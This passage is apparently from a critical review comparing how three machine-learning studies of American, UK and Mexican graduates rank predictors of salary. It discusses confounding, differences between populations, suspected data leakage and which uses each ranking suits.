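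Gomez-Cravioto and colleagues call four variables actionable: university grades, years worked abroad, weekly hours and first income. They suggest that students who want a high salary focus more on these variables. First income is the oddest choice, since it is an earlier measurement of the outcome. A high first salary may lead to a higher one later, but it also reflects other causes of high pay, such as field of study, ability and family contacts.

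In the survey, Gomez-Cravioto and colleagues found a median monthly income of 40,100 pesos for alumni with no years abroad, 60,000 for those with one to three years and 117,362 for those with more. These figures don't show what a typical student would gain by working abroad. People who have spent over three years abroad tend to be older, and many may still live there, where both salaries and prices can be much higher. Those who get a job and a visa abroad might also have done well at home.

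The model's own results limit the advice on weekly hours. Its income predictions stop rising at 35 to 40 hours for alumni who live abroad and at 55 to 60 hours for those in Mexico, so even the model predicts no gain from longer hours for people who already work that much.

The researchers also hope their findings will encourage employers to be open about salaries and reduce the gender pay gap. This advice is better supported because the survey does show a gap, but the study didn't test whether openness would narrow it.

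### Why the three orders differ

| | Zhou and Ramezani | Henshaw and colleagues | Gomez-Cravioto and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Americans aged about 30 to 41 with wages | Recent UK graduates | Alumni of one Mexican university, mostly aged 27 to 60 |
| Outcome | Annual pay in three bands | Salary in four groups | High or low current income |
| Top three | Degree, occupation, sex | University, age, academic year | Age, gender, years abroad |
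| Place of sex | 3rd of 11 | 16th of 21 | 2nd of 20 |

The three rankings would differ even without the faults in the analyses, because the studies cover different people. Everyone in the Mexican and UK data went to university, so having a degree can't separate them as it does people in the American survey. The Mexican alumni all went to the same university, so their data lacks the variable that ranked first in the UK.

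The age ranges also differ, with the Americans aged 30 to 41 and the Mexican alumni 27 to 60. If ages are spread evenly within each range, the average distance from the mean is 2.75 years for the Americans and 8.25 years for the Mexican alumni. Age would then score three times as high in the Mexican data even if a year of age counted equally in both.

The rankings also depend on which predictors each model includes. The American model includes occupation, which reduces the importance assigned to education. The UK model has no variable for occupation, so the importance assigned to a university whose graduates often become lawyers or engineers also reflects those jobs. The Mexican model includes first income, which probably reduces the importance assigned to subject studied and grades.

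Sex ranks so differently partly because the three groups are at different career stages. Among the Mexican alumni, men out-earned women by 3,151 pesos a month in first incomes and by 26,845 pesos in current ones. A low rank for sex in a study of new graduates could therefore mean that the gap hasn't opened yet, or it could come from the faulty tree, and readers can't tell which from the study.

### What each ranking is good for

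An agency that wants to find people with low pay could use a model like the American one. In the test, 79 percent of the records that the forest placed under $50,000 belonged there, compared with 58 percent of all records, although some of that gain may come from recognising people. The agency would have to retrain the model with a much lower threshold, since more than half of the sample earned under $50,000, and add people without wages, who may need help most. The preprint cites a closer example by Aiken and colleagues, who trained algorithms on survey data to recognise poverty in mobile-phone records. This reduced the number of poor people wrongly left out of an aid programme by 4 to 21 percent.

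The drop-one results are more useful than the SHAP ranking for this purpose. They suggest that the agency could leave out the father's schooling, at a loss of 0.3 points, and perhaps the list of past jobs used to calculate "tenure", which takes a long time to collect, at a loss of 0.4. It should test leaving out both at once before shortening the questionnaire, because each may carry information that overlaps with the other or with something else.

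The UK ranking is most useful for finding faults in the model. Accuracy jumped to 99 percent, and the top-ranked variable can identify individual people, which is good reason to check the split between training and test data. The researchers could instead rank the variables in the forest, whose 72 percent accuracy is believable, and treat each university as a category rather than a number. If university still ranked first, they would know that it carries information about pay, and could ask how much of that information already existed when the students applied.

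All three studies can suggest questions for further research. In the American data, accuracy falls when industry is left out, which suggests that pay differs a lot between industries even within the same occupational group. Researchers could follow workers who change industry but not occupation, for example after a factory closes, and see whether their pay changes.

The most promising question comes from the Mexican study's plot of SHAP values by age, not from its ranking. Women's predicted income rises through their twenties and then levels off, and the gap between men and women keeps widening after 30. Children, promotions and moves between employers could each produce that pattern, and each would call for a different policy. The university could ask the same alumni every few years about their pay, jobs and children to find out which change comes first.
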